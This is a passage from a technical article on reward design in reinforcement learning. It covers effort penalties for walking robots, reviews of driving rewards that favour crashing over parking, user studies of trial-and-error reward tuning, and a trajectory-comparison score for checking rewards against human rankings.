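| Robot | Steps | Task return | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Falls at step 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Hardly moves | 100 | 20 | 8 |

The two faulty robots have identical component totals. Both scored better on wear and worse on the task, which looks like the result of too heavy a wear penalty. That may be true of the robot that hardly moves, but the other walked normally until it lost its balance, and a lighter penalty might not help it. Here the episode length is enough to tell them apart.

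*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* splits predicted rewards by time step. For the robot that falls, task reward and wear would both drop to zero at step 20, when it falls. For the one that hardly moves, both would stay low throughout. These curves are averages, so a predicted task reward of 0.5 at step 30 could mean that the robot falls before then in half of its episodes, or that it always slows to half speed. The method can also predict the probability of an event such as a fall, which would tell these two cases apart.

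Such predictions have to cover many future steps. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, rewards more than H steps ahead can contribute up to γ^H/(1 − γ) to the value. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 37 for H = 100 and 0.7 for H = 500.

Two reward components that change at the same moment may have different causes. In their 2024 work on causal state distillation, Lu and colleagues draw a graph in which one feature of the state can affect several components, and they train a network to learn which features matter for each. The training also favours features that carry little information about the other components. This keeps the explanations distinct, but it may make it harder to find a shared cause, such as a tilting body that affects speed, balance and wear at once.

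The shared cause can even be the code that measures the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), the account of Verma's search agent, explains that the reward function received only the model's text and the correct answer, so it had to extract from that text the signals for search cost, repeated searches and use of evidence. If a malformed tag hid a search from that code, the recorded search cost would fall, a repeated search might disappear from the count, and the score for using evidence could drop because the retrieved passage was missing. The three curves would suggest that the agent had stopped searching, when only its formatting had changed.

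An experiment can settle such cases if it changes only the suspected cause. For the search agent, a developer could correct the tags in the recorded text and recalculate the rewards. For the robot, a designer could rerun the same policy with a simulated support that prevents falls. If task reward and wear both return to their normal totals, the fall explains both changes. If the robot stays upright but still hardly moves, the penalty could be the cause, and the next step is to retrain with a lower penalty weight.

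## How designers choose and check rewards: reviews and user studies

A designer can run every diagnostic described so far and still choose a bad reward. Most designers work by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the weights. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way.

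### Would the reward rather crash or stay parked?

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning. They examined ten closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. The rewards in these papers typically add up terms for progress, comfort and safety. A car can avoid most of the penalties by staying parked, much as a robot can by standing still.

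The review proposes eight checks. Four test for definite faults: extra rewards that may change the best policy, disagreement with people about which of two trips is better, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that appear in trained behaviour. The other four test for warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

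A designer can check a reward without training an agent by picking two whole trajectories that any sensible person would rank the same way and adding up the reward for each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards they examined, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

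The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, is one of the seven. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which the review describes as ranging from 0 to 1. The penalty for complete destruction therefore cancels the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 500, while a parked car earns 0.

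For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. They solved for the success rate p at which driving and parking have equal value:

value of parking = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing

One of these rewards comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving among pedestrians. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, another 0.1 whenever the car accelerates or brakes, and 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) for a collision. The table applies this formula to the review's figures for a 40-metre trip.

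| Trip | Time | Smoothness | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 29.6 seconds | −29.6 | −1.8 | 0 | −31.4 |
| Stays parked for 120 seconds | −120 | 0 | 0 | −120 |
| Crashes halfway at average speed | −14.8 | −0.9 | −2,326 | −2,342 |

Here p is 0.96, so driving has a higher expected reward than parking even if the car crashes on one trip in 27. The review prints a total of −515.71 for the crash, which fits a collision at zero speed and would make driving the better choice at even higher crash rates. Much of this tolerance for crashes comes from the time penalty. If the parked car's episode ended after 60 seconds, the penalty for parking would be only 60, and driving would have the higher expected reward only if the car crashed on fewer than about one trip in 81. A time limit can therefore change how often the car can crash before parking becomes the better choice, even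 if the collision penalty stays the same.

All nine rewards allowed more crashes per kilometre than the review's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest, from LeTS-Drive, allowed about 2,000 times as many. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Early in training, a much heavier collision penalty might teach a car never to drive. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true weight as the car improves, much as the ANYmal team did with its torque penalty. Knox and colleagues didn't test the idea on cars.

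Knox and colleagues' warning about double counting applies to wear. A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both penalize crash damage to the car, but only the second also penalizes a driving style that wears out parts. Knox and colleagues would count repair costs only once, and they suggest expressing every outcome in money so that the terms need no arbitrary weights. For a robot, the weight on wear would then follow from the price of replacement parts and the value of the work. The designer would still need a good estimate of how much wear each movement causes.

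Readers of the original papers could rarely have made these calculations themselves, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Any of these can change the effect of a penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It called for an automatic one, because driving is so complex that checking rewards by hand is impractical.

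### How experts tune a reward

Booth and colleagues studied trial-and-error reward design using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

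They first trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 107 rewards tested with four learning algorithms, the rank correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The scores covered all of training, so some of these differences reflect how fast agents learned rather than their final behavior. Even so, a weight that looks best in a sweep with one algorithm may be a poor choice for another.

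Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, about an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. Of the final rewards, 83 per cent led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only with neighbouring corners would have missed many of the faulty rewards.

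One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that leaves to eat eventually has to walk back hungry and thirsty, losing 1 at nearly every step. Each number seems reasonable by itself, since being only hungry is better than being both hungry and thirsty.

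In the study, 83 per cent of the experts rated states one at a time, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up. Someone who judges a torque penalty by its size at a single step makes the same mistake.

The researchers also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their rewards, but their test was broad. They counted a reward as overfitted if the participant had earlier tried one that did much better with any of three standard algorithms, even if the participant had chosen a different algorithm. They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the real task and once as an adjustable aid to learning. The study used a toy task with no effort penalty, so the failure rates may not carry over to robotics.

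### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned trajectory comparison into a score. A person ranks several trajectories, and the designer checks whether the reward puts each pair in the same order. Without ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

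In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on a tenth of its trips averages 4, so it scores higher than parking, though a person would probably prefer to park. The reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five of the six pairs, giving a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

A reward can score highly and still have a serious fault. Suppose an expert ranks 20 runs of a walking robot and places the run where it stands still last. If a reward places that run first but orders the rest correctly, its ranking differs from the expert's on 19 of 190 pairs, which gives a score of 0.8. Training on that reward could still produce a robot that stands still. If the sample contained no such run, the reward would score a perfect 1. The researchers recommend a varied sample, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

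Eleven practitioners had to pick the better of two rewards for the hunger and thirst task. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent with it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so the score was based on perfect information that a real expert might not provide.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, including two for engine use. All of them could see the total reward for each recorded landing, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards touched down on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors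 were 18 and 20 percentage points. Agents trained on the simulator's default reward achieved 100 per cent.

Participants who had the score adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it, so the score saved little work. The success measure did not include fuel, so the study doesn't show whether the score helps people balance landing against engine use. The score also doesn't identify which term is causing the problem, and Muslimani and colleagues leave that for future work.

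They also trained reward weights automatically to maximise a smooth version of the score. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, training on rankings that favoured timid driving raised the collision penalty from its default of 0.5 to 2.4 and cut the weight on overtaking to zero. The resulting agents collided less but finished further back.

### Do component charts help people understand an agent?

A chart of component values might help a designer find the faulty term, but most user studies have tested such charts on people who don't design rewards. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 students with no training in AI to watch an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Some students saw bars showing how much of each of six kinds of reward the agent expected, some saw maps of the parts of the game that most affected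 its predictions, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

Afterwards, the students described how the agent made decisions. Only those who saw both the bars and the maps did significantly better than the control group. The two groups that saw bars, pooled together, also did better than the two that didn't.

The bars did expose a flaw in the agent, which predicted large penalties for hitting friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies and would not have hit a friend. Eight students noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. These predictions came from training, when the agent sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and they remained after the exploration stopped. A robot's predicted fall penalty could be too high for the same reason.

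More information didn't always help students predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the students who saw everything predicted worst and the control group predicted best. At another decision, everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong. Anderson and colleagues conclude that different situations call for different explanations.

Septon and colleagues tested whether people can tell which reward component an agent values most, with 127 participants on a highway driving task and 159 on Pac-Man. Some participants saw bar charts of the reward components, some saw a summary of moments when the agent's choice mattered most, such as when its best action was worth far more than its worst, and some saw both. The bars improved accuracy in both tasks, while the summaries alone helped only in Pac-Man. Adding summaries to the bars did not improve accuracy overall, though it seemed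 to help when an agent's priorities were close. People who saw bars were more accurate than those who saw only summaries but no more confident or satisfied, so a designer's satisfaction with a chart is poor evidence that it works.

The researchers acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, since a bar chart of priorities comes close to giving the answer. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes a test closer to a designer's problem. Researchers train agents in the same environment on different rewards, then ask people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. One of those goals could include an excessive effort penalty.

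### A checking procedure

These studies suggest three steps for checking a reward with an effort penalty.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Define and measure task success separately from the reward | Booth and colleagues recommend it, but did not compare designers who do this with designers who don't |
| Compare whole trajectories before training | It exposed faults in seven of nine driving rewards, and two small user studies support the alignment score |
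| Remove one term and retrain | Researchers have used it on many simulated robots, but these user studies did not test whether it helps designers |

For a walking robot, the trajectories should include a good run, a slower but gentler one, an early fall and a full episode of standing still. The designer should add up every reward term for each trajectory under the actual rule for ending episodes, with and without discounting. If standing still scores higher than the good run, the reward needs changing before training. This check can't show what behavior an agent will discover, so the designer has to repeat it with trajectories from the trained agent.

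Component logs can suggest which term to remove first. The retraining needs several random seeds and preferably a second algorithm or discount factor, given how much rankings changed in Booth and colleagues' experiments. Overlapping terms can also make the test misleading. If torque and power penalties both discourage walking, removing only one may change nothing because the other still keeps the robot from moving. The designer should then remove both at once before concluding that effort penalties are not the cause.
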